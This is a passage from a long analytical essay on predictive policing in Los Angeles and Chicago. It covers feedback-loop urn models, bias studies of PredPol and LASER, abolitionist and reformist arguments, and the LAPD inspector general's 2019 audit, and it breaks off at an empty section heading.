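Accurate forecasts could still lead to unfair policing. PredPol's founders looked for this in the Los Angeles trial by comparing arrests on days when the algorithm chose which squares to patrol with arrests on days when analysts chose them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reported no significant difference in the share of arrests involving racial minorities. Officers made more arrests in the algorithm's squares than in the analysts', but those squares also had more crime.

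This is useful evidence against the claim that PredPol made arrests more biased than they already were. It cannot show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts may have been sending officers to the same neighborhoods for years. The minority share of arrests also doesn't measure changes in the total. Suppose officers make 100 arrests a month, 80 of them of Black or Latino residents, and extra patrols double both numbers. The minority share is still 80%, but officers now arrest 80 more Black or Latino people each month.

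Arrest figures also leave out people whom officers stop, question and release. The trial could not have detected a bias that builds slowly, because it switched between the two maps at random from day to day and both maps drew on the same crime records.

### The feedback loop with two districts

A slow bias of that kind could come from a feedback loop, in which patrols find crime where police send them and those findings direct later patrols. Danielle Ensign and four colleagues analyze this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn model from probability theory. The urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the town's only officer to the district that matches its color, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in.

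Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district. Of the first 1,000 visits, about 600 go to A and turn up 60 crimes, while 400 go to B and turn up 40. The urn now holds 120 red balls and 80 black ones. The two districts are identical, but the split is still 60 to 40, and the new records seem to confirm it.

Chance will move the split a little, mostly in the early days. Ensign and colleagues use a known result to show that A's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution, here with parameters 60 and 40, which has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. In roughly 19 out of 20 such towns, A's share would therefore settle between 50% and 70%. If the officer had chosen a district by coin toss each day, the records would have shown that the two were equal.

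Now suppose B has slightly more crime, so that the officer finds crime on 11% of visits to B and 10% of visits to A. The officer will eventually go only to B, even though B has just 52% of the crime. A visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, each extra ball makes later visits to B more likely, and nothing in the process stops this cycle.

With rates this close, however, the process is extremely slow. On the average path from 60 and 40, A, the district with less crime, gets most of the patrols until the urn holds about 7,000 balls. That takes some 65,000 visits, or almost 18 years at ten visits a day. B would not get 90% of the visits until the urn held more than 100 trillion balls. When two districts have similar crime rates, the practical danger is that an old error persists. The runaway in the paper's title requires a bigger difference in crime, or records that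 expire so that the balance can shift faster.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers find in the places they visit most. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in color. While 60% of the balls are red, this keeps 40% of the records from A and 60% of those from B. Over 1,000 visits with the unequal rates, it works like this:

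| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 60 | 44 |
| Share of records kept | 40% | 60% |
| Records added | 24 | 26.4 |

The new records have the same ratio as the true crime rates, 10 to 11, and the split moves toward 52% for B. If the crime rates were equal, the rule would add 24 records to each district and move the split toward 50%. A department could apply the rule without changing PredPol's code, because it only filters the input records.

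The rule discards about half of the crimes that officers find, which is a real loss where crimes are few. A department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled places. Either way, it needs to know where its officers were and which crimes they found for themselves. The Markup asked 38 departments for data on officers' visits to the boxes, but only Plainfield would or could supply more than a few days' worth.

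The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If drug use were the same in both districts, but officers searched teenagers on sight in A and mostly drove past them in B, each visit to A might produce twice as many drug cases. The corrected records would then settle at two to one, because the correction adjusts for how often officers visit a place but not for what they do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when police records do not follow the true crime rates.

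### Crimes that victims report

Victims report crimes such as car theft whether or not police are patrolling nearby. When Ensign and colleagues included daily reports of this kind from both districts, the feedback loop became much weaker. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, if victims' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives A a long-run share of 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. With discoveries alone, A's share was zero. The error grows as the crime rates move apart, and in simulations of PredPol itself, the forecasts drifted away from the true rates even when the data included victims' reports.

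The feedback objection is therefore weak against PredPol as the LAPD was using it by 2019, when it forecast only vehicle crimes. An officer patrolling a red box will seldom find a stolen car that its owner would not have reported. If the patrol deters thieves, reports from the box will fall, and later forecasts will tend to move elsewhere. LASER's field interview cards were far more exposed to the feedback loop.

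Victims' reports have their own bias. According to Bureau of Justice Statistics figures that The Markup cites, victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022. An earlier bureau report found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to call the police than white and better-off ones. If that holds for thefts from cars, two neighborhoods with the same number of thefts could get different numbers of red boxes even if police patrolled both equally.

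Some departments also used PredPol for crimes that officers mostly discover themselves. In Piscataway, New Jersey, it made nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug offenses. The company told The Markup that it advises departments not to include crimes that leave so much to an officer's discretion, but that the departments decide which crimes to include.

### Drug records in Oakland

Drug crime is where the feedback loop should be strongest, because neither buyer nor seller is likely to call the police. In a well-known 2016 paper, *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods,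 although surveys show that people of different races use drugs at similar rates.

Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data, in which police records were far out of proportion to estimated drug use. The area with the most records had 609 drug incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, but estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high in the first. They also simulated patrols in the two areas with the most records, 609 and 379, using an urn model in which old records gradually expired. Within 1,000 simulated days, the officer was going only to the area with 609. If patrols had matched estimated drug use, that area would have received 57% of them.

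No Oakland officer followed these forecasts. The estimates also assume that people commit drug crimes where they live, but police may be responding to complaints about dealing on particular corners. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. HRDAG adds that extra patrols would distort the records even if the estimates were wrong, provided officers found more crime in the places they visited. The simulation is good evidence against using police drug records to direct patrols, but it provides much less evidence about car theft.

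### Where PredPol's boxes fell

Lum and Isaac had to simulate PredPol's forecasts because the company did not publish the real ones. In 2020 and 2021, reporters downloaded millions of the real forecasts from an unsecured server reached through a page on the LAPD's website. The Markup's 2021 analysis compared 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American cities and counties with census data for neighborhoods of about 600 to 3,000 people.

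In 32 of the 38 places, the neighborhoods with the most forecasts had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28, the neighborhoods with the fewest forecasts had a larger share of white residents. In 27, the neighborhoods with the most forecasts had more low-income households. These relationships were often weak. The typical correlation between forecasts and the Black share of residents was only 0.16, and for the white share it was −0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

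A few neighborhoods had an unusually high number of forecasts. One in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, averaged 19 a day for nearly two years. The company said the department had set up too many shifts and so received duplicate forecasts.

The Markup compared where the boxes fell with who lived nearby, but not with the amount of crime. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, replied that residents of neighborhoods with more boxes reported more crime. The analysis cannot rule out that he is right and the boxes reflected a real difference in demand for the police. The reporters also found little sign that the boxes changed what officers did. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the boxes were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day.

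The disagreement is partly about what fairness means. Suppose two neighborhoods have equal populations, but one has 20 car thefts a month and the other has 10. If police divide patrols in proportion to thefts, residents of the first see twice as many officers. If police divide patrols equally, the second gets twice as much protection for each theft. No algorithm can satisfy both standards when the theft rates differ.

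PredPol's founders measured this trade-off for Indianapolis. According to The Markup, a 2018 study that one of them led found that the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The researchers found that they could reduce the gap by changing the algorithm. This made it less accurate, but they thought it might still be more accurate than human predictions. PredPol did not adopt the change. MacDonald said it would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims, and that the company had not sent the study to its police customers because it was independent academic work.

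### Chicago's list of likely victims

Forecasts about people are harder to test, because police can use a name in many more ways than they can use a map square. In March 2013 Chicago's police commanders received the first version of the Strategic Subject List, with 426 names. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built a model that estimated who was likely to be killed, scoring people with arrest records by their links to homicide victims. Someone arrested with a future victim had a first-degree link, and someone arrested with that person but not with the victim had a second-degree link. The model gave recent links more weight, and its risk estimate rose more steeply with each additional link. Police staff then reviewed the ranking and changed some of the names.

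Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the list for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The department would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers had to construct a comparison group. They drew it from 17,754 people who had arrest records and at least one link to a victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrest history and risk. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for the difference.

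Over the following year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but the police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. After the list came out, homicides across the city fell by about four a month. The researchers found similar drops when they repeated the analysis with release dates up to seven months earlier or later, and concluded that an existing decline explained the change.

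The result may reflect how little the police did with the names. Commanders had no practical instructions, and more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at management meetings did not mention the list. In most districts, all the program did was lead officers to make more contact with the people on it. Lum and Isaac describe one case, in which a police commander came unannounced to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes.

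Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If so, a list that was supposed to identify people in danger helped the police arrest them instead. The arrests could also make the forecasts look better than they were, because police had looked first at people on the list.

The evaluation covered only the first version of the list and did not test how accurate its scores were. Even a more accurate model would have been limited by how rare homicide is. Saunders and colleagues note that even someone at very high risk might have a 1% chance of being a victim in a given year. If that had been true of all 426 people on the list, about four of them would have been killed. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out, so preventing those four deaths would have reduced the total by about 1%.

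### What better data and methods could fix

Several of these defects have technical remedies. A department can leave out drug offenses and other crimes that officers mostly discover themselves, and filter or reweight the officer-discovered crimes it does use. It can mark fewer boxes, for shorter periods, and check for mistakes such as Jacksonville's duplicate shifts. Before paying for the software, it can compare the predictions with a simple map of last year's crimes. Independent researchers could run larger trials, since much of the doubt about PredPol comes from small samples and from the founders' role in testing their own product.

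Police data can be only partly corrected for unreported crime. Surveys can show that some groups call the police more often than others, and a department could adjust for that across a city. But surveys include too few people to give a reliable figure for a single block, which is the scale at which PredPol worked. Better records also would not change how rare some crimes are. In a city like Plainfield, with about one relevant crime a day, most of 80 boxes predicted for a day must be wrong, however good the software is.

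Better data would also not settle how to divide patrols between neighborhoods with different amounts of crime. An engineer can calculate how much accuracy a more equal map would lose, but deciding whether to accept that loss is political, and so is deciding what to do with a forecast. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers used another method, risk terrain modeling, which combines crime records with information about land use, and found that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots. Police could have used the same map to send more patrol cars, but a housing organization used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

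## The argument for ending the tools rather than repairing them

The Newark map led to new green spaces because community groups acted on it. Most crime forecasts go to the police instead, and the abolitionist case against predictive policing starts from that difference. In *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (2022), Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer and an organizer with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, argues that whether a technology is just depends mainly on who uses it. He compares police algorithms to the water hoses and dogs that police turned on the Black freedom movement in the 1960s. Few people think of a hose as harmful, and aiming it more accurately would not have helped the protesters.

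The coalition does not set out its case in numbered steps, but its texts and Rahman's essay support this reconstruction:

1. Most of the harm of predictive policing comes from what police do with a prediction, not from mistakes in it.
2. A more accurate or fairer tool therefore strengthens a harmful practice.
3. Reform gives the police legitimacy, money and new powers.
4. Communities can pursue safety by other means.

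If all four claims are true, police should give up the tools and nobody should try to improve them. The coalition's 2018 report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, reflects this view. According to Community Resource Hub's summary, the report does not ask for more transparency or oversight, because the coalition considers policing "inherently violent and flawed by design".

### Harm from correct predictions

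The coalition has also complained about bad data. According to The Intercept, the 2018 report described a "racist feedback loop", which better records might weaken.

The coalition's later report, *Automating Banishment*, published in November 2021, focuses more on the purpose of the policing. It grew out of research into whether algorithmic hot spots contributed to the police killing of a Skid Row resident. The coalition lists five purposes data-driven policing can serve: banishing people from their homes, containing them outside areas that police want to secure for gentrification, leaving areas to decay, extracting wealth or labor, and eliminating people by killing or imprisoning them. An accurate forecast would serve any of these purposes at least as well as an inaccurate one.

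The most serious evidence for ending the tools is a series of police killings, none of which a more accurate heat map would obviously have prevented. *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, an essay by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition for the Law and Political Economy Project, reports that LAPD officers killed six men and boys in or around LASER Zones during six months of 2016. All six were Black or Latino, four were teenagers, and officers shot four of them in the back.

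But the figures do not show that LASER caused the deaths. The LAPD killed 21 people in the whole year, according to Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It's time to fight back*, a magazine essay based on a report that Rahman helped write. Police drew the zones around dense clusters of violent crime, where officers were more likely to use force with or without the program. To measure the zones' effect, researchers would have to compare police killings on the same streets before and after the zones existed, or compare killings in the zones with those on similar streets elsewhere.

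The coalition also claims that the LAPD selected the zones by "demographic profiling". LASER's designers did propose targeted policing in areas with more Black residents, fewer owner-occupied homes and more households headed by women. Rahman traces this proposal to a June 2016 report, written almost five years after the program began. The report is troubling evidence of how the designers thought, but it cannot explain how police chose the earlier zones.

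### Harm from mistakes

Mistakes also hurt people. Rahman writes that a fifth of the people on LASER's lists had never been arrested. The coalition's own essay claims they had no prior arrests "or police contact", which is harder to believe because police contacts were one of the main ways people got points. Reason's *Futuristic Tech-Driven Policing Will Only Be as Good as the Cops Doing It* cites the inspector general's finding that 44% of listed people had at most one arrest for a violent crime. About half had never been arrested for a gun crime.

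A mistake can do even more damage when police use software to identify a suspect. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in front of her two children. They went to her door only because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to gas station footage of a robbery and carjacking. As Inquest recounts, police detained her for 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges a month later.

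A Los Angeles Times editorial in March 2019 praised the activists but opposed scrapping the tools. That would make sense if most of the harm came from mistakes.

Abolitionists have a good reply in the case of LASER. Better selection rules might have changed the names on an area's list, but a back-up replaced anyone who left it, so officers would still have had 12 people to stop and visit. This reply does not work for Woodruff's case, because the Detroit police had no quota of suspects to fill. The claim that most of the harm comes from correct use is therefore stronger for lists and patrols than for police software in general.

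The same claim weakens the case for ending only the tools. If the harm comes from the police, taking away their software leaves its source in place, and officers will go back to choosing targets by habit and hunch. Rahman accepts this. He asks what police should use instead of data, and what would be left except the "subjective racism that data was supposed to replace", and answers that policing should be abolished.

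Anyone who wants to keep the police but end the tools has to show that the tools add harm of their own. *Automating Banishment* suggests that data-mining might do so in two ways, by helping the police coordinate with others who want to displace residents and by making old practices look scientific and therefore harder to challenge.

### Whether a better tool must mean more policing

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition distrusts attempts to measure and reduce the harm of police technology. The coalition's *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform* criticizes researchers who try to "calibrate the precise toll" of the tools, as though some level of racial harm were acceptable. It also argues that police systems become harder to dismantle once their supporters describe them in terms of accountability and community.

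*Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, shares much of the coalition's diagnosis but recommends more use of algorithms. It accepts that prisons and policing do serious harm, that reform can do little about most of it, and that the remedy is less imprisonment and less policing. Machine learning would help decide where to cut. A state could rank its prisoners by their predicted risk of reoffending, release those with the lowest risk first, and stop when further releases would increase crime. It could reduce street stops, traffic stops and patrols in a similar way.

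The article draws these estimates from studies of existing algorithms:

| Practice | Possible reduction | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Jail before trial | 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people held | Crime |
| Parole | Release of 50% to 80% of eligible prisoners | Crime |
| Street stops | 42% to 88% fewer | Recovery of dangerous contraband |
| Patrols | No police on half or more of city blocks | Criminal victimization |

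If these figures are even roughly right, a more accurate tool doesn't have to strengthen a harmful practice. Suppose officers make 1,000 street stops a month and find 50 illegal guns. By these estimates, they could find the same 50 guns with 120 to 580 stops. That would mean at least 420 fewer stops each month, which matters a great deal if being stopped is the harm.

The article also argues that the usual tests of fairness can mislead when a policy greatly reduces total punishment. Its example is a country with a million prisoners, 33% of them Black, where Black people make up 12% of the population. If a fair prison population would have the same racial makeup as the general population, 210,000 Black people are in prison because of their race. An algorithm then helps the country cut its prison population to 100,000, of whom 40% are Black. The system has become less fair by the measure of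 racial shares, but the number of Black people imprisoned because of their race has fallen by 87%, to 28,000. The article calls this percentage drop "bias-impact".

An abolitionist can reply that the algorithm only ranks people, and officials decide how many to stop or release. A department that could find 50 guns with 580 stops could also keep making 1,000 stops and find more guns. The LAPD made a similar choice when Palantir sped up the work of the department's analysts, who then produced more bulletins.

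Courts have not always used risk scores as reformers hoped. Inquest describes a Pennsylvania tool that was supposed to divert more people from prison but took nearly ten years to develop and had no effect on sentencing. In Virginia, judges who used risk scores gave young and Black defendants harsher sentences than older and white defendants with the same scores.

*Abolition by Algorithm* concedes that no jurisdiction has achieved reductions as large as those it describes. It attributes this to badly designed policies and probably the wrong algorithms, and suggests that legislators could easily correct the main faults. But a law that capped the number of stops would cause most of the reduction. The algorithm would help officers choose which stops to give up, so that the cap did less harm to public safety.

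The estimates for patrols also need more caution than those for jail. The article supports its policing proposals by citing Mohler and colleagues' trial of PredPol's method, which tested where officers should spend their spare patrol time but not what happens when patrols leave. And because crime is so concentrated, many of the blocks that would lose patrols probably get few now.

A more accurate tool is therefore likely to strengthen a harmful practice when the police are free to decide how to use the extra accuracy. The same tool could help reduce that practice if there were a binding limit on stops or detention. Inquest grants that reducing bias can sometimes lessen harm, but objects that debating whether the tools are fair presumes that police and courts should have them.

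### What reform has given the police

Predictive policing began as a reform, as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition points out in *Data-Driven Policing*, an article for Critical Resistance's publication *The Abolitionist*. In 2014 the Vera Institute, a national advocacy nonprofit, published a report with the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance that held up the LAPD's LASER program as an example of a new approach to police analysis. When Los Angeles residents opposed the program, LAPD officials cited the report to defend it. This is good evidence that reformers can give a police program legitimacy.

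The coalition's examples involving money are less clear. In 2017 the LAPD hired the Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University's law school, to consult the public on rules for body cameras. After adopting the rules, the department paid Axon $36 million for cameras, storage and data analysis. The Policing Project's funders include Axon, Microsoft, Amazon and ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot detectors to police. ShotSpotter has cited the Policing Project's research to promote its products.

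Readers of the Policing Project's research should know about this funding because it gives the group a reason to prefer regulating police technology to banning it. The funding does not show that the LAPD bought the cameras because of the rules. The department may have already decided to use cameras and wanted rules for that reason.

The coalition also describes how the LAPD invited Brian Hofer, who runs the reform group Secure Justice, to present his proposals for regulating surveillance. Emails the coalition obtained show that Hofer had privately told the police that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under his model. Two months after the presentation, the department included his proposals in a request for a $213 million budget increase. The coalition's essay does not break down that figure, so readers cannot tell how much of the money was connected to Hofer.

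Reform can also widen police powers when it makes a program fairer by extending surveillance to more people. When the coalition formed in 2011, some reformers wanted national security surveillance to follow criteria that did not openly discriminate against Muslims. The coalition objected that neutral criteria would let police watch anyone whose behavior they considered suspicious.

Rahman finds a similar pattern in the 1960s. Citing the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argues that outrage over police dogs and fire hoses helped bring about federal police modernization laws that paid for equipment and supported more militarized tactics. He also writes about August Vollmer, who became LAPD chief in 1923. Vollmer championed police training and science, and his curriculum included eugenics. His example shows that a police reformer can be a racist, but it is weak evidence about whether a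 particular rule today would reduce how many people police stop.

In Vice, Hamid Khan, the coalition's founder, and Pete White, founder of the Los Angeles Community Action Network, apply the argument to surveillance oversight ordinances. These local laws require public reports and a vote before police can acquire or keep a surveillance technology. Khan and White argue that the laws let police describe their own tools in flattering terms to officials who are likely to approve them. They cite New York, where a 2020 law required the police to publish policies and audits of their surveillance. The police reports presented the surveillance as harmless and valuable, and groups that had celebrated the law soon called it weak.

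Khan and White would oppose the tools even if the public voted for them. They note that most white Americans once approved of segregation, which did not make it just. So a better hearing with better information would not satisfy them.

These examples do not show what would have happened without reform. Police data collection expanded widely after September 11, and cheaper storage and better software would have tempted departments anyway. LASER had been running for two and a half years when the Vera Institute endorsed it, although the coalition's essay dates the endorsement to the program's launch. But the coalition could fairly answer that LASER's federal grants came from a "smart policing" initiative, which was itself a reform.

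Comparing cities would help settle the question. Khan and White counted 15 cities that had passed versions of the oversight law they oppose. Researchers could compare police tools and budgets in those cities with those in similar cities that had no such law. If surveillance grew just as fast in both groups, the laws would not be making things worse, though they might be useless.

The coalition can still argue more narrowly that reform makes a program harder to remove, whether or not it increases surveillance. The LAPD's use of the Vera report shows how that might happen, although the endorsement did not save LASER.

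### Andrew Ferguson's "accountability" product

The coalition found another example in emails sent by Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor and former public defender. In 2019, a month after LASER ended and while the LAPD was still using PredPol, Ferguson wrote to an LAPD deputy chief to suggest "predictive policing 2.0", with a "pivot to a more police accountability focus". He sent the same idea to the product manager of a forecasting tool that ShotSpotter now sells, asking whether the company had considered a product "branded solely for police accountability". By the coalition's account, he added that the product did not need to work differently from the existing one, "but it would be just pitched differently".

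In April 2020 the LAPD stopped using PredPol and announced a new data program, promising "overall accountability". The company behind PredPol later changed its name to Geolitica and adopted similar language. The coalition presents the emails as an example of reformers helping police keep discredited tools under a new description.

The timing suggests that the LAPD may have taken Ferguson's advice, but the quoted emails do not show that it did. They are even weaker evidence of why PredPol changed its name, because he wrote to a different vendor.

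In *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017), Ferguson proposed using data to hold police accountable, and he devoted a chapter, *Blue Data*, to data on the police themselves. Apolitical, a website about public policy, describes his position as a middle way between police enthusiasts and their harshest critics. He thought constant public accountability was the only way to get the benefits of data-driven policing while limiting its harms.

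There is also an innocent reason an accountability product might need no new functions. Software that records where patrol cars go can help a commander direct officers and also show residents which neighborhoods those officers visit most. But residents would need access to the data, and Ferguson was writing to a police department and a software vendor about how to brand the product. His emails are therefore good evidence for the coalition's fear that the same software could return under a better name, even if his aim was to make the police more accountable.

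Ferguson later became blunter. In an interview with Kelly Hayes for the Truthout podcast *Movement Memos*, he said both place-based and person-based prediction had "largely failed". He credited activists with almost a decade of pressure in Los Angeles, and said police had no good answers when community groups questioned them. He complained that departments could not show the software reduced crime, that it used money they could have invested in communities, and that nobody had asked residents whether they wanted it. A cheap, effective tool that residents had approved would meet most of these objections, but the coalition would still want to abolish it.

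### Safety without the tools or without the police

It is much easier to show that a city can be safe without predictive software than without police. Ending PredPol takes no officers off the street, so the city loses only whatever the software added to their work. The LAPD had trouble showing that it added anything, as the title of MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* suggests. In the field trial, crime was almost the same whether officers used the algorithm's maps or the analysts' maps, so a department could go back to its analysts at little apparent risk.

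Abolishing the police would be far riskier. According to *Abolition by Algorithm*, a large body of research shows that even moderate across-the-board cuts to police and prisons substantially increase serious crime. One study it cites, by Piza and Chillar, compared New Jersey's two largest cities after Newark laid off police officers and Jersey City did not. The article predicts that the deeper cuts abolitionists want would do more damage, and that poor and non-white Americans would suffer most.

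Public support for such cuts also fell quickly. In June 2020, 41% of Democrats supported defunding the police, but after homicides rose, only 25% did in 2021. The Minneapolis city council unanimously pledged to disband the police force after Floyd's murder but never disbanded it.

Abolitionists can answer that laying off officers is not the same as replacing them. A city that cuts its police to save money may spend nothing on housing, health care or other services that could prevent violence. Studies of such cuts therefore do not measure the effect of spending the money on those services instead. This criticism is fair, but abolitionists still have to show that their replacements work.

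The coalition describes a network of independent community groups that would provide health care, meals, political education and self-defense. Inquest recommends releasing elderly prisoners and giving more support to people leaving prison, and says strong evidence supports both. These measures could shrink prisons and help people rebuild their lives, but they leave open who should respond when someone is shooting in the street.

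The coalition responds to the complaint that abolitionists only criticize by saying that it is building community power, and asks what reformers have built apart from "new policies and tools that are used to hunt us". This response addresses organizing, but residents may be asking about crime. Khan and White's claim that policing "will not bring us safety" is also stronger than their case against surveillance requires.

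### How people in Chicago used the same evidence of bias

People can agree that a police algorithm shows bias and still disagree about what to do. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about a crime prediction algorithm that University of Chicago researchers had published in 2022. No police department was using it. Its developers also used it to study arrests and reported an "enforcement bias". When crime rose in wealthier neighborhoods, arrests rose too, but in poorer neighborhoods arrests fell without a matching fall in crime.

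Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people, some of whom they found through earlier interviewees. They interviewed seven people from community organizations, six researchers and five people who worked in or with the public sector, including two police officers. The interviews lasted 39 minutes on average and covered algorithmic bias, policing and possible remedies. Ziosi and Pruss then read the transcripts several times to identify common themes. Only eight of the 18 participants had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm, so some of the others could speak only about policing in general.

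The study groups the responses under six verbs. Some participants wanted to *reform* policing, for example by distributing patrols more fairly, while others used the data to *reaffirm* what police already did. Some wanted to *reject* prediction, and some wanted to use their own data to *reveal* police misconduct. Others wanted to *reframe* crime as a result of social conditions, or to *repair* families and communities; the study does not use "repair" to mean fixing software.

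One police officer denied there was a bias problem. "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be," he said. Three researchers thought police were in the wrong places, and one of them argued that people in violent neighborhoods wanted more officers. The leader of an organization that helps people after prison opposed using the tool "in any way, shape or form".

PredPol's critics usually complain that poor neighborhoods get too many patrols, but the developers found that wealthier neighborhoods seemed to get more from the police. This is a reason to send more officers to poor neighborhoods if patrols protect people, but if patrols are themselves the harm, sending more would make matters worse. The data cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about the effects of policing rather than its distribution.

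People's views of the tool did not always follow from their views of the police. The researcher who spoke of a demand for more officers also called the algorithm "a pretty inefficient way" to decide where to send them. One of the tool's developers did not want police to use it directly for that purpose. A police officer worried that such technology would keep his colleagues at their computers when their job was to be among people. A research group that worked with victims of police violence had built its own algorithm to find patterns in complaints against officers.

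Ziosi and Pruss do not support developing crime prediction tools in any form, and they conclude that a response centered on affected communities would exclude them. A sample of 18 can show that some people hold these positions, but not how many people in Chicago do. The interviews also suggest that affected communities are divided. A member of one community organization acknowledged that many older Black residents want more police, and explained that "it's the only tool they know". If that explanation is right, these residents might change their minds when a city offers them something else that works. If it is wrong, a campaign to abolish the police in their name would go against their wishes.

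## Why Los Angeles ended LASER and PredPol

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had to find out how LASER worked before it could campaign to end the program. On May 10, 2017, it asked the LAPD for records under California's public records law, which gives an agency ten days to respond. It requested the grant applications, the criteria for choosing "chronic offenders", a list of the databases Palantir searched and every bulletin since the program began. In June the department asked for two more weeks, and in July it promised the records by the end of the month but did not send any.

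The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued on February 13, 2018. Its complaint, *Verified CPRA Petition*, gives the group's goal as "rescinding" LASER and says that in 2015, too, the department handed over documents only after a lawsuit. After the 2018 suit, the department slowly began to release records, according to CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing, even after scrapping controversial program*.

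In May 2018 the coalition published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which drew on police documents and residents' testimony. The coalition also asked the inspector general to conduct his own review. At the police commission's hearing on July 24, LAPD commanders defended the programs. On August 14 the commissioners ordered a review of LASER, PredPol and ELUCD, a company that surveys residents through advertisements on their phones. Courthouse News noted that they left out Suspicious Activity Reporting, the program the coalition had formed to fight.

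That same month the department suspended LASER's list of chronic offenders without telling the public. The inspector general's report revealed the suspension in March 2019, and Jamie Garcia, a coalition organizer, told MuckRock that she hadn't known about it until then.

### What the auditors found in the database

The Office of the Inspector General's report, dated March 12, 2019, found that 112 of the 637 people in the database had no points, apparently because some areas had skipped the scoring. The highest score was 101. The database also included people already in custody and people arrested only for non-violent crimes.

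The finding that 44% of listed people had at most one violent-crime arrest, and about half had none for a gun, is based on the 255 people with separate scores for each category. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* described the second group as people who "had never been arrested for gun-related crimes", but the data may not support that, because the auditors calculated the number of arrests by dividing points by five, and the 2017 checklist gave no points for arrests more than two years old. Some analysts probably counted older arrests anyway, since one person's score implied 18 violent-crime arrests, which is unlikely within two years. The figures are good evidence that the scoring was unreliable, but weaker evidence of how violent the listed people had been.

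The bulletins were just as uneven. Newton, where LASER began, gave the auditors only four and said its officers had never received them. Nine of the 16 areas that submitted bulletins used the approved format, which warned that a bulletin alone did not justify a stop. One area's bulletins told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". The department's checklist said that stops should be legal "in many situations", and the auditors replied that every stop needs a legal basis.

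The auditors had more trouble determining how the list affected the people on it. Almost 30% of the people in the database had no recorded activity after they were added. About a third of the 2,250 entries described arrests and 14% described stops, but the auditors usually could not tell whether LASER had led to them. When officers went to someone's home or otherwise tried to make contact, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time.

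The auditors linked one misconduct complaint and one use of force to people's status as chronic offenders. These low numbers are only mildly reassuring, because the department had not told many of these people that they were on a list, so they were unlikely to complain about it. The auditors also searched only for incidents involving the 637 people in the database, so they did not test the coalition's claims about police killings in and around the zones.

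### How many of the listed people were Black

The database did not record race, so the auditors looked it up for the 233 people with active listings. (The database showed 234, but one person appeared twice.) They then compared the group's racial makeup with that of the people the LAPD had arrested for serious violent crimes from 2012 to 2018.

| Group | Share of active listings | Share of violent-crime arrests |
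|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |

The coalition has given a much higher figure, saying that nearly half of those listed were Black. Both figures could be correct if they describe different lists. The auditors did not look up the race of the 403 people with inactive listings. If 48% of everyone in the database were Black, about 58% of the people with inactive listings would have to be Black, almost twice the share among active listings.

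The coalition may also have counted bulletins, which were more numerous, with more than 800 produced according to Courthouse News. Older bulletins would have come from fewer places, because LASER operated only in Newton and three South Bureau areas until 2016. Some areas had not moved their older records into the database when the department created it in 2017. These differences could explain the gap, but it is unclear which list the coalition used, so "nearly half" is not a reliable correction of the audit's 31%.

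The comparison with arrests is also limited because analysts built the list largely from arrest reports. The list would therefore resemble the department's arrests even if officers had been arresting people unfairly. The comparison does suggest that the selection process added little racial disparity beyond what was already in the arrests, at least among active listings.

### Parked cars and one-minute visits

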